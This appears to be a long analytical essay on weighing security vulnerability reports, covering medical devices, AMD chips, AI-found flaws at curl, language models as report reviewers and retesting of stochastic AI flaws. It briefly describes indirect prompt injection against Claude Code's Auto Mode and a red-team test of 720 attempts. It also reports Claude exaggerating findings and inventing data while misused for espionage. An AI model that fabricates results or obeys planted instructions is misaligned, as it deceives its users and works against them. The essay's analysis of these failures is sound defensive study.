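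A team working for Muddy Waters' lawyers settled that question. Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, by a paid member of the team, describes how they first watched MedSec send commands from a modified monitor to a defibrillator, and confirmed the shocks with a meter attached to the device's leads. They then opened a second monitor, installed MedSec's software on it and sent commands to the defibrillator themselves from several feet away. This took less than three hours.

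They also worked out why the attack succeeded. The implant accepted any command that carried the right three-byte code, and one fixed code always worked. St. Jude's usual method of calculating the code used encryption keys so short that the team broke them in under a second on a laptop. But MedSec had not shown that anyone could take over patients' monitors through the internet, so an attack on thousands of people at once remained hypothetical.

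In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that somebody could alter a monitor and use it to drain an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks, but it knew of no patient who had been harmed. Contrary to the cardiologist's advice, the agency told patients in a safety notice to keep their monitors plugged in, because the benefits outweighed the risks and the repair would arrive through the monitor's connection. Payne (2017) reproduced the notice in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified in St. Jude Medical's Implantable Cardiac Devices*.

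So the central claim was true, but the evidence for the crash was weak. The financial forecasts did badly at first. Muddy Waters had said the disclosure could sink St. Jude's $25 billion sale to Abbott, but Fortune's *St. Jude Releases Cyber Updates For Heart Devices After U.S. Probe* (2017) reports that Abbott completed the purchase in January 2017. Mezher (2017), in *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*, noted that nobody had recalled the devices or halted sales. But the FDA later issued a recall for many of them, so the forecasts were not entirely wrong.

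It is harder to say whether Muddy Waters exaggerated how easy the attacks were. It wrote that "low level hackers" could apparently exploit key flaws, whereas CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), a US government advisory, says an attacker would need high skill. But the advisory concerns a flaw in the monitor's connection to St. Jude's servers, not attacks that involve altering the monitor by hand. The team that needed only three hours consisted of experts using software MedSec had already written.

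Critics attacked both the crash evidence and the profit-sharing deal, but only the criticism of the evidence bore on whether the devices were safe. The criticism of the deal raised a fair ethical question about publishing a danger to patients for money, but St. Jude would have had to repair its monitors whatever the answer.

### AMD's processors

The second case began on 13 March 2018, when the little-known company CTS Labs announced 13 vulnerabilities in products from the chip maker AMD. It had given AMD less than a day's notice, though it had registered a website for the announcement weeks earlier. Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018) quotes a disclaimer in which CTS Labs said it might have an economic interest in the companies it wrote about. About half an hour after the announcement, the financial firm Viceroy Research published an "obituary" for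 AMD that valued the company at $0.00. CTS Labs would not discuss its clients when Motherboard asked about its motives.

Many experts thought the announcement was an attempt to lower AMD's share price. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, called it stock manipulation, and AMD said it had never heard of CTS Labs, according to HotHardware's *Linus Torvalds Calls BS On CTS Labs*. Readers also had a good reason for doubt unrelated to money, because the public paper left out the technical details they needed to test the claims.

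However, CTS Labs had given the details to another security company, Trail of Bits, and paid it to check them. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirms that the demonstration code worked as described on the hardware tested. It also says that most users faced no immediate risk, a finding that would not have suited a client hoping for alarm. Another company, Check Point, examined the findings without payment. Check Point Research's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) calls the way CTS Labs published "very irresponsible" but says that the claims, if correct, still deserve discussion.

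AMD took eight days to confirm the flaws. It promised repairs within weeks and stressed that an attacker would first need administrative access, which already gives wide control of a computer (Cutress, 2018, *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*). CTS-Labs replied that AMD was playing down the danger and that several repairs would probably take months. It also pointed out that AMD had designed the affected security processor partly to keep data safe from administrators.

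Both had a point. An attacker needed control of the computer to use the flaws, so Viceroy's prediction of bankruptcy was absurd, and AMD's shares rose on the day of the announcement. But according to Trail of Bits, an attacker who already had control could use the flaws to stay on the machine, undetected by ordinary security products, even after its owner reinstalled the operating system. The demonstration code proved that the flaws existed but not how much they mattered, so the interests of both companies could more easily influence what they said about the flaws' importance.

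### Developers who warn about their own models

Security companies that report flaws in AI products often sell protection against them. Mindgard and Cathedral are both security companies. Mindgard reported a flaw in the coding tool Cursor, and Cathedral is in dispute with the AI developer Anthropic over an intrusion. A frightening report may bring a security company customers, but a demonstration that fails in public could just as easily drive them away.

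When an AI developer warns that its own model is dangerously capable, the warning also advertises the model. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to be released publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, describes some of Anthropic's evidence, including 181 usable attacks that the model built from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two by its predecessor. The post calls the restricted release responsible but objects that the public had seen little of the evidence.

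The researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Mashable that Anthropic had left out the rate of false positives, a comparison with existing security tools, and how much human review the findings had needed. She also wondered whether the company was trying to attract investment. That suspicion is hard to test, but anyone with access to the results could supply the missing figures.

Anthropic supplied some of these figures in May. Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and rated 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. Roughly three in ten of the real flaws were therefore less serious than Mythos had estimated. Anthropic projected that the existing findings would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, assuming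 that the 4,450 unchecked ones are confirmed at the same rate.

Maintainers had different experiences with Mythos. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, wrote that of five findings Mythos reported, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. He concluded that the excitement was "primarily marketing", in a passage quoted on Bubbles, and saw no evidence that the model did much better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl, so fewer real flaws were left to find, and one well-inspected project is a poor guide to others. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos, far more than it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

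In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) noted that developers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities, and objected to Anthropic's asking for trust while withholding details. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, itself a security vendor, counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger and a larger number that were withdrawn or duplicates. It therefore questioned the high rate of true positives.

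The ledger is weaker evidence against that rate than it seems. Duplicates can be real flaws, and a flaw may be unfixed only because no engineer has got to it yet. Withdrawn findings would count against Anthropic if they turned out to be false, so it would help if the ledger listed them separately from duplicates.

The later evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find real vulnerabilities in large numbers. It gives less support to the idea that the model was far ahead of every other tool, which both Stenberg and Schneier on Security rejected. Anthropic may well have benefited from the publicity, but that doesn't help determine whether the number of real flaws was 1,587 or zero.

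An earlier warning gave outsiders much less to check. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. It claimed that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence, ended by encouraging security teams to adopt the technology. It also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented data, an admission unlikely to appear in an advertisement.

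The main objection was again the missing evidence. Investigators normally publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and computer addresses. Other defenders can search their own systems for these traces, but Anthropic had provided none, as the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. One security consultant, quoted by The Stack, called the paper "90% Flex 10% Value".

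Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) does include indicators for a Russian espionage operation, and Microsoft had separately described one of the methods used in it. Anthropic also wrote that the approach it documented in 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This claim makes the 2025 account more plausible, but it comes from the same company, and nobody can use it to check the 80 to 90% figure.

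### Critics suspected of serving a rival

A critic may also have a hidden backer. OpenAI suggested this about several non-profits in 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left and later started a competing AI company. In a court filing that April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". It then sent legal demands for documents (subpoenas) to groups that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional business.

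Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received two subpoenas from OpenAI, one for the organisation and one for him personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered one as Calvin was sitting down to dinner. In an account reprinted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers that Encode had worked on. He believed the company was using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He said Musk had no involvement with Encode.

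OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different explanation. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that delivery by a deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, one of the company's lawyers, told reporters that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

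Particle News reported that at least seven non-profits received subpoenas. Six had played no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. Several denied receiving money from Musk, and some reported consequences such as difficulty getting insurance.

The critics' funding could matter in one respect. If a single sponsor funded all seven groups, their agreement would be weaker evidence, as Goldman's point about experts who follow each other implies. But the groups' main criticisms concerned a bill that anyone could read and a restructuring that state officials could examine. Even if a rival had funded all the criticism, readers would still have had to decide whether the arguments were right, and OpenAI stood to gain if they looked at the funding instead.

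### The recipient's own stake

Vendors have interests too. A company that judges a report invalid avoids paying a bounty, and may avoid an expensive repair or an embarrassing announcement. But it risks a much larger loss if an attacker later uses the flaw. That loss is uncertain and may come years later, when someone else is in charge.

St. Jude's records show unusually directly how a recipient can lean towards the reassuring answer. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) describes what the agency found when it inspected the company's factory in February 2017. St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment in April 2014, more than two years before MedSec's findings became public. The assessors concluded that the company had not adequately controlled several risks, but St. Jude failed to carry their findings accurately into its own ratings and rated the risks acceptable. The assessors had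 also identified as a hazard a universal unlock code, which sounds very much like the fixed code that Muddy Waters' experts later used.

The same letter covers a battery defect unrelated to hacking. Between 2011 and 2014, St. Jude repeatedly recorded the cause of early battery failure as undetermined, even when its supplier had found evidence of a short circuit. It then based its risk estimates only on "confirmed" cases. Managers and medical advisers heard in November 2014 that the defect had caused no deaths, although one patient had died and the company had finished analysing that patient's device in August. St. Jude kept distributing the batteries until October 2016.

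The FDA did not say why employees made these choices, and some may have been honest mistakes, but each choice made the products look safer. Demanding certainty can sound like scientific caution while producing the result that suits the organisation. An analyst who closes Ana's report because Ana has not conclusively proved where the two sentences came from might be doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

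A vendor's stake also makes its admissions more informative. AMD had strong reasons to deny the flaws CTS Labs reported, so its confirmation was better evidence than another announcement from CTS Labs would have been. A denial would have been weaker evidence, unless it came with test results that others could check.

### How much proof to ask for

Recipients can use Goldman's ratios as a practical rule for weighing a reporter's motive. Suppose one report in five is true and the recipient wants to be 90% sure before interrupting the engineers. A disinterested reporter's word has a ratio of 4, which moves the odds from 4 to 1 against to even, or a 50% chance that the report is true, still short of 90%. A report from someone who would have raised the alarm whether or not it was true leaves the odds unchanged.

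Suppose the recipient has a test that succeeds for 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. After one successful test, the disinterested reporter's claim is 90% likely to be true, but the interested reporter's is only 69% likely. A second, independent success raises the interested reporter's figure to 95%. The recipient should therefore ask the interested reporter for more proof, and preferably have somebody without a stake repeat the test on different equipment.

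The quality of the proof matters more than the amount. Muddy Waters' error messages also appeared on a device that nobody had attacked, so a hundred screenshots of them would have added almost no evidence. Ana's proof of concept was far stronger. If her invented phrase is a thousand times more likely to appear with a real leak than without one, her claim is 99.9% likely to be true when she has nothing to gain from it, and 99.6% likely when she would have made it for the bounty whether or not it was true.

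## Judging a report by how it is written

Until a few years ago, a clear technical report was fairly good evidence that its author had found a real flaw. To report a flaw in curl, someone had to read the code, work out which part failed and explain the failure in terms a programmer would accept. Few people could write such a report about a flaw that didn't exist, and even fewer had a reason to, so bad reports were usually easy to recognize. Stenberg wrote in January 2024 that curl's bounty had always attracted people who searched the code for suspicious patterns and sent in whatever they found, but that the team could discard their reports almost as easily as crude spam.

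Suppose 80% of true reports are well written, compared with 20% of false ones. Goldman's likelihood ratio is then 4, so good writing multiplies the odds that a report is true by 4. If a language model lets senders of false reports write as well as senders of true ones, the ratio falls to 1, and good writing is no longer evidence that a report is true. The recipient also loses time, because somebody now has to look for the reported flaw before rejecting the report.

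### What maintainers say they want

In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) asked maintainers who had reviewed bounty reports what helped and what hindered them. Fifty-one maintainers listed benefits, difficulties and useful features, 90 rated those items, and 17 gave interviews. Most had no security background.

Detailed reports ranked third among ten benefits, behind private disclosure and having many people examine the project. The maintainers mostly took detail to mean whatever helped them see the flaw for themselves. One interviewee called "ease of reproducibility" the most important thing, and seven said the best reports included a usable proof of concept. Some also wanted to know where in the code the problem was, because a demonstration alone had left them searching for the cause.

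One maintainer complained of not understanding what a reporter was trying to say, and another of receiving a corrupt screenshot. Eleven of the 17 said that reporters overstated how serious their findings were. Maintainers listed low-quality reports and spam more often than any other difficulty, but in the ratings these came fifth of twelve. Reporters' preoccupation with money or public credit came first, followed by pressure to answer quickly.

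None of the 40 items on the list concerns grammar or fluency, which is mildly reassuring for people who write poor English. But the study recorded what maintainers said they valued, and a tired reader may respond to fluency without noticing. Fluent reports also tend to be more detailed, as a well-known case at Facebook illustrates.

### A true report that Facebook dismissed

In 2013 Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian researcher, discovered that he could post on the Facebook page of someone who had not accepted him as a friend. He reported this at least twice. According to his account, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Facebook page hacked by peeved security researcher*, one reply said that his link produced an error and another said "sorry this is not a bug". So he posted a message on the page of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The English was full of mistakes, but the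 message explained the flaw, and its presence on Zuckerberg's page proved it. Facebook quickly fixed the problem.

The company's explanations differed slightly. TahawulTech reports that Matt Jones, a Facebook engineer, said hundreds of reports arrived every day and some reporters were difficult to communicate with. But he added that many of the best reports came from people whose English was not great, and that the company had paid such programme participants over $1 million in total. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, denied that language was the cause. In TNW's *Facebook to clarify processes behind whitehat program after bug reported*, he says the missing detail made the message look like "yet another misrouted user report". He also admits that his staff were "too hasty and dismissive" and should have told Shreateh what was missing.

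Sullivan is probably right about the lack of detail, since a report with a broken link and no clear steps would have failed in fluent English too. But language may also have contributed. A person who struggles with English is likely to write less, and an analyst who has to guess at the meaning may give up before asking a question. Facebook also had a reason to prefer the explanation that made its staff look less prejudiced. To separate the two causes, someone would have to send the same steps in fluent and in broken English.

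Facebook paid Shreateh no bounty because he had demonstrated the flaw on real people's pages instead of the test accounts it provided. It promised clearer instructions on what a report should contain, which would help any reporter, fluent or not.

### The first slop reports at curl

A slop report is a machine-written report that reads well but describes no real flaw. The best-documented history of such reports comes from the curl project, which publishes most of its correspondence with people who report flaws. Its software has an estimated 30 billion installations.

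The project started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. Before it ended, the bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg considered it a success for most of the time it ran.

An early slop report arrived in the autumn of 2023, the day before curl was due to announce a serious vulnerability. The sender claimed that the secret fix had already leaked. But the text mixed details from several old vulnerabilities, and the sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so the team closed the report quickly.

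The next example took longer to assess. On 28 December 2023, somebody reported a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. The report was tidy and in good English, it included a proposed repair, and the sender had a decent HackerOne reputation. Stenberg read the relevant code three times in 19 minutes without finding the fault. He asked where it was, received a series of confused answers and closed the report that afternoon.

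By May 2025 the fabrications had become more elaborate. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) describes a report of a supposed exploit of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run. The function that supposedly failed did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

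In July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* how much time such reports take. Each one occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for half an hour to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Some of those people had only about three hours a week for curl. Eight worthless reports had arrived in the previous week.

### Declarations, bans and ridicule

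In May 2025 the curl project began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and promised to ban anyone who sent slop. Stenberg said in the announcement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help.

Brockmeier writes that the declaration worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Bans did little because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. For the same reason, the points that HackerOne deducts for a bad report hardly worried newcomers. Stenberg also tried public ridicule, which deterred some people but not enough.

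Others suggested charging a fee for each report. Stenberg decided against it because international payments would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. Instead, the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send invented ones.

Money cannot have been the whole reason. HackerOne found that the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg could not explain the difference. Many of the senders also seemed to believe they were helping, and might have kept sending reports without a bounty.

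When the project ended its bounty, it also left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub, but it returned within weeks. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the move was a mistake. Among other drawbacks, GitHub gave the team no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop, so outsiders could no longer have checked the team's decisions to reject reports.

### From slop to accurate reports

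Useful AI-assisted reports had begun to arrive well before the bounty closed. In August 2025, three months after Stenberg said he had never seen a valid one, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability that it had apparently found with an AI agent. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers, working largely with the AI code analyser ZeroPath, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, and the curl team made about 50 repairs from it. For several months, people using the same kind of technology sent curl some of its worst reports and some of its best.

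The balance changed in about March 2026. On 22 April Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) |
| Start of the bounty to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
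| 2025 | Two or three a week for much of the year | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Better AI tools were probably the main reason the reports improved, though ending the bounty may have driven some careless reporters away. Early in February Stenberg thought that ending it might make little difference, but by the end of the month he reported that the bad reports had largely stopped. He wasn't sure whether the lost reward or the move to GitHub was responsible. Neither explains why good reports then arrived in record numbers from people who could no longer earn anything. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, but it suggests a cause that affected every project at once, as better AI tools would.

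Accurate reports created a different problem. In May the team was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg's wife was worried about his hours. In July the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. The maintainers came back rested, and Stenberg knew of no harm to users, though he acknowledged it was too early to be certain. But reports from people without such contracts had to wait, however well or badly they were written, so a reader who wants to avoid missed reports has reason to count that month too.

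On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported the first high-severity vulnerability in curl since October 2023. Under unusual conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The researcher had used the company's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source code for flaws. The curl team confirmed the problem within hours, and Stenberg praised the report and its demonstration.

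According to Stenberg, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Some of the 81 came from companies that examined the code with the project, so the two totals are not strictly comparable. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help assess them. Only the more serious ones still go through HackerOne privately.

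### What machine-like writing was worth

*Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk in February, lists the signs by which Stenberg recognised machine writing, including excessive politeness, perfect English, capital letters throughout the title, emoji, too many bullet points and great length. When he asked a question, the answer was again too long, full of apologies and often off the subject. A report from someone like Shreateh would have shown few of these signs, but it might have shown most of them if he had asked a chatbot to correct his English.

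In January 2024, Stenberg wrote that he saw nothing wrong with using AI to translate or phrase a report, and that signs of AI use alone should not count against a reporter. But he suspected that maintainers would learn to dismiss reports because of those signs. His 2026 slides list the rejection of real reports as a risk of the flood. Nobody seems to have counted how many real reports curl rejected for this reason.

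Rejecting reports that sounded machine-written could not have solved curl's problem, even when such writing was a strong sign of a worthless report. In July 2025 Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as slop, while about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities and the other 75% were neither. If the team could have thrown out all the slop unread without losing a genuine report, it would have saved perhaps a fifth of the reading, and the share of genuine reports would have risen from one in 20 to one in 16. Most of the bad reports would still have been in the queue. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled some of the people who sent the remaining bad reports, without leaving obvious traces in the text.

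The cue then quickly lost its value. As of May 2025, curl had never received a valid AI-assisted report, so it would apparently have lost nothing by rejecting every report that read as machine-written. By August that rule would have risked discarding valid reports, and by the following spring it would have discarded mostly good work. In a post from about late October 2026, Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. If all reports, true and false, are AI-assisted, the likelihood ratio is 1 again, as it would be if nobody used AI.

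Some readers had not noticed the change and kept telling Stenberg to ignore the slop. He replied in the October post that ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI had found them would leave curl's users exposed. A reader who learned in 2025 to close such reports unread may never notice that the style no longer indicates a false report. One remedy is to keep investigating a small random sample of the reports that a rule would reject, and to drop the rule when true ones start turning up.

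Stenberg still dislikes how the reports are written. They are repetitive and hundreds of lines long, even when the problem is simple. He recommends that reporters write a short first paragraph in their own words and put the machine's full account below it. This would help the analyst whether or not the claim is true, and a reporter who cannot write the paragraph may not have understood the finding.

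He also notes that the reports often come with good demonstrations, which used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work and now take "just a prompt or two". Including a proof of concept is therefore becoming as easy as writing good prose, and the fake HTTP/3 report included one too. But the recipient can run a proof of concept, and the faked one would have failed.

### Language models as reviewers

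Machines that can write reports might also help to sort them, as HackerOne's automated agents already do. Zheng and colleagues tested how well several language models could predict reviewers' decisions from a report's text alone. They told GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, to act as an expert reviewer and answer only 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. They gave the Chinese model DeepSeek the same task, and also tested RoBERTa, the older and much smaller model they had trained for their analysis of borderline reports.

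A second test used only reports of information disclosure, in which a system reveals something it should keep private. For each new report, software found the three most similar cases in a collection of past reports. GPT-5 then received those cases and their outcomes, with the reason for each rejection. In other versions, it received the organisation's scope, or both the scope and the past cases.

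| Model and information | Valid reports it accepted | Invalid reports it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **All kinds of report** | | |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 85% | 44% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past decisions | 96% | 43% |
| **Information disclosure only** | | |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5 with scope | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-5 with past cases | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-5 with both | 79% | 86% |

GPT-5's overall accuracy in the first test was 82%. Reviewers had accepted 86% of the reports, so a program that accepted every report would have been more accurate. GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports and about 72% of the invalid ones, which gives its approval a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Its approval would therefore have given an analyst almost no reason to change their mind about a report.

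Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models relied on how the text sounded. This fits the results, but they did not test it directly, for example by rewriting the same claim in different styles. Some of the mistakes have a simpler cause. A model cannot identify a real problem as out of scope if it has not been given the scope, and a text-only model cannot assess a report that consists mainly of a screenshot or video.

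The past cases raised the likelihood ratio of GPT-5's approval from 1.2 to about 6 on the information-disclosure reports. An experienced analyst knows which harmless disclosures people report again and again, and the cases supplied some of that knowledge. The list of products in scope hardly helped, perhaps because it was mostly web addresses and didn't explain what kinds of problem the organisation cared about.

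Letting the improved version close reports by itself would still be risky, because reviewers had accepted about 41% of the reports it rejected. Using it to decide which reports a person reads first would be safer. The test also treated every past decision as correct. If reviewers had favoured well-known reporters or misjudged an unfamiliar kind of flaw, a model trained on their decisions would repeat the mistake.

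GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may sort reports better. Evidence from curl suggests that telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs remains difficult. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 findings that it had classed as vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed about five. They considered 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one completely wrong, because the suggested fix would have created the weakness it was supposed to remove.

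So 41 of the 45 findings described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards. The overloaded team had recently tightened those standards to exclude faults that were unlikely ever to affect anybody. The scanner was searching code, not sorting strangers' reports, but a machine reviewer would also have to judge what counts as a vulnerability. In this batch, the scanner was much better at finding real problems than at judging their importance. Stenberg found the same weakness in AI-assisted reports generally, and said human reporters had it too.

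### Machine-written research on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum where researchers publish and discuss much of their work on AI risk. Anybody can submit a post, but moderators review a newcomer's first contributions before they appear. By 2025 the moderators were receiving many submissions that chatbots had largely written, often sent by people who sincerely believed they had made a discovery. The forum's standard rejection notice mentions conversations that supposedly reveal a model's hidden properties, and new theories about recursion, emergence or machine consciousness.

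The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, published in March 2025, allowed writers to use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, could vouch for everything in the result and avoided the typical style of a chatbot. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. This was meant to restore the effort that good writing used to require. But moderators cannot see how long a writer spent, so in practice they have to judge from the text.

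They have a harder task than curl's maintainers. A report about curl may be long and irritating, but somebody can run the demonstration. A new theory of how language models represent goals may include no experiment, and an expert might need a day to find the error in it. Rejecting chatbot prose is quicker, and it is probably right most of the time when the author has understood little of what the model produced.

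The policy will harm some sincere newcomers. A researcher who thinks in Portuguese and asks a model to put a sound argument into English may produce the style that the policy forbids. Readers could accept the same paragraph from an established member because they know that member's earlier work. The newcomer can rewrite the post in plainer, less perfect English and try again, but only if told that the style was the problem. Facebook failed to give Shreateh the same help.

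Nobody knows how often this happens, but it could be measured. LessWrong keeps rejected posts on a public page. An editor could rewrite a random sample of them in an ordinary style, mix them with accepted posts by other newcomers, and ask researchers who had seen none of the posts to rate the ideas. The check would be simpler for curl, where somebody could retest each claim in the reports that the team rejected as slop in 2025.

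## Testing the claim instead of the reporter

A recipient who repeats the reporter's steps and sees the same result no longer has to weigh the reporter's name, motives or prose. One careful attempt is often enough to check a report about conventional software, but a true report about an AI system can fail the same kind of test, and a misleading one can pass it.

### Why a true report can fail

A language model's answers vary because it draws each word, or part of a word, from a set of weighted possibilities. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, a study of forms for reporting AI flaws, that this variation makes judgements difficult because a model has no distinct "exploited" state for a reviewer to look for.

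The reviewer may also be testing a different system from the one the reporter used. Anthropic's Claude comes in several model families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking. People use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access route and user's location to fix a flaw. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the study collect only the model's name, or rely on reporters to enter the other details in a free-text box.

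Many reporters could not name the version of the model they used. Companies run their models on their own servers and can replace one without telling users. If Ana reports a fault on Monday and an update happens to remove it on Tuesday, an analyst who tries her steps on Wednesday will not see the fault and may conclude that she made it up.

A model's answer can depend on earlier messages in the conversation, uploaded files, stored user preferences and hidden instructions from the company. An analyst who pastes Ana's request into an empty conversation may therefore be running a different test.

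### How many attempts a reviewer needs

Suppose the bad output appears with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing nothing in n attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To keep that chance at or below some limit α, the reviewer needs this many attempts, rounded up:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

The table uses a limit of 5%.

| How often the flaw appears | Chance of seeing nothing in 5 attempts | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
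|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

If a flaw appears in 20% of attempts, five attempts will miss it about a third of the time. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a report of such a flaw is as likely to be true as false, and that a false report would never produce the bad output. After five attempts without the bad output, the report still has a one-in-four chance of being true. After 14, the chance is about 4%. A reviewer who closes the report as Not Applicable after five attempts may take five reputation points from someone who described the flaw accurately.

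The reporter's own estimate of the rate is also uncertain. Ana saw the leak in 9 of 40 attempts, or 22.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. A tester would need 12 attempts if the rate is 22.5%, but 24 if it is 12%. Reporters are also likely to overestimate the rate, because they start counting when something strange happens. Ana should count only the attempts she made after the conversation that first made her suspicious.

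The formula doesn't hold when the chance of seeing the flaw differs between accounts, as it might while a company is gradually introducing an update. If a flaw appears in 40% of attempts on half of all accounts and never on the others, the average is still 20%, but a reviewer who makes all 14 attempts from their usual test account has a 50% chance of seeing nothing. Using a different account for each attempt lowers that chance to the 4% given by the formula.

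Making more attempts doesn't have to take much longer. A script can send a request 59 times, and if the bad output is as distinctive as Ana's invented phrase, a text search can count the results. Other claims are harder to test. If somebody reports that an assistant gives women worse career advice than men, no single answer proves it, so the reviewer has to compare two rates. Suppose the assistant discourages 20% of women and 10% of men from applying for a job. A test would need about 200 conversations for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somebody would have to decide which answers were discouraging.

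### What a screenshot can support

A single success can also mislead, by making a rare flaw look common. If a flaw appears in 1% of attempts, someone who tries the request 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A screenshot of the result would look the same if the rate were 90%. On social media, thousands of people may try the same trick, and only the few who get a strange answer post it. The screenshot may also leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for exactly that answer.

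A genuine screenshot is evidence that a system can do something, but very weak evidence of how often it does. A rare fault can still be serious, since one that occurs once in a thousand requests will occur about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. Some vendors nevertheless exclude reports of rare behaviour by policy. OpenAI (2026), for example, accepts reports of attacks that use outside text to hijack its agents only if the attacks work at least 50% of the time.

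A reviewer also needs more than a few attempts to apply a threshold like that. If the reviewer tries ten times and requires five successes, an attack that really works 40% of the time will pass in 37% of tests, and one that works 60% of the time will fail in 17%.

### Two results for Claude Code's Auto Mode

In August 2026, two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced figures that seem impossible to reconcile. Claude Code can write and run code on a user's computer. In its Auto Mode, an automatic classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. One danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to make an agent that reads it act against its user.

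Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or the two other Claude models in the Auto Mode test.

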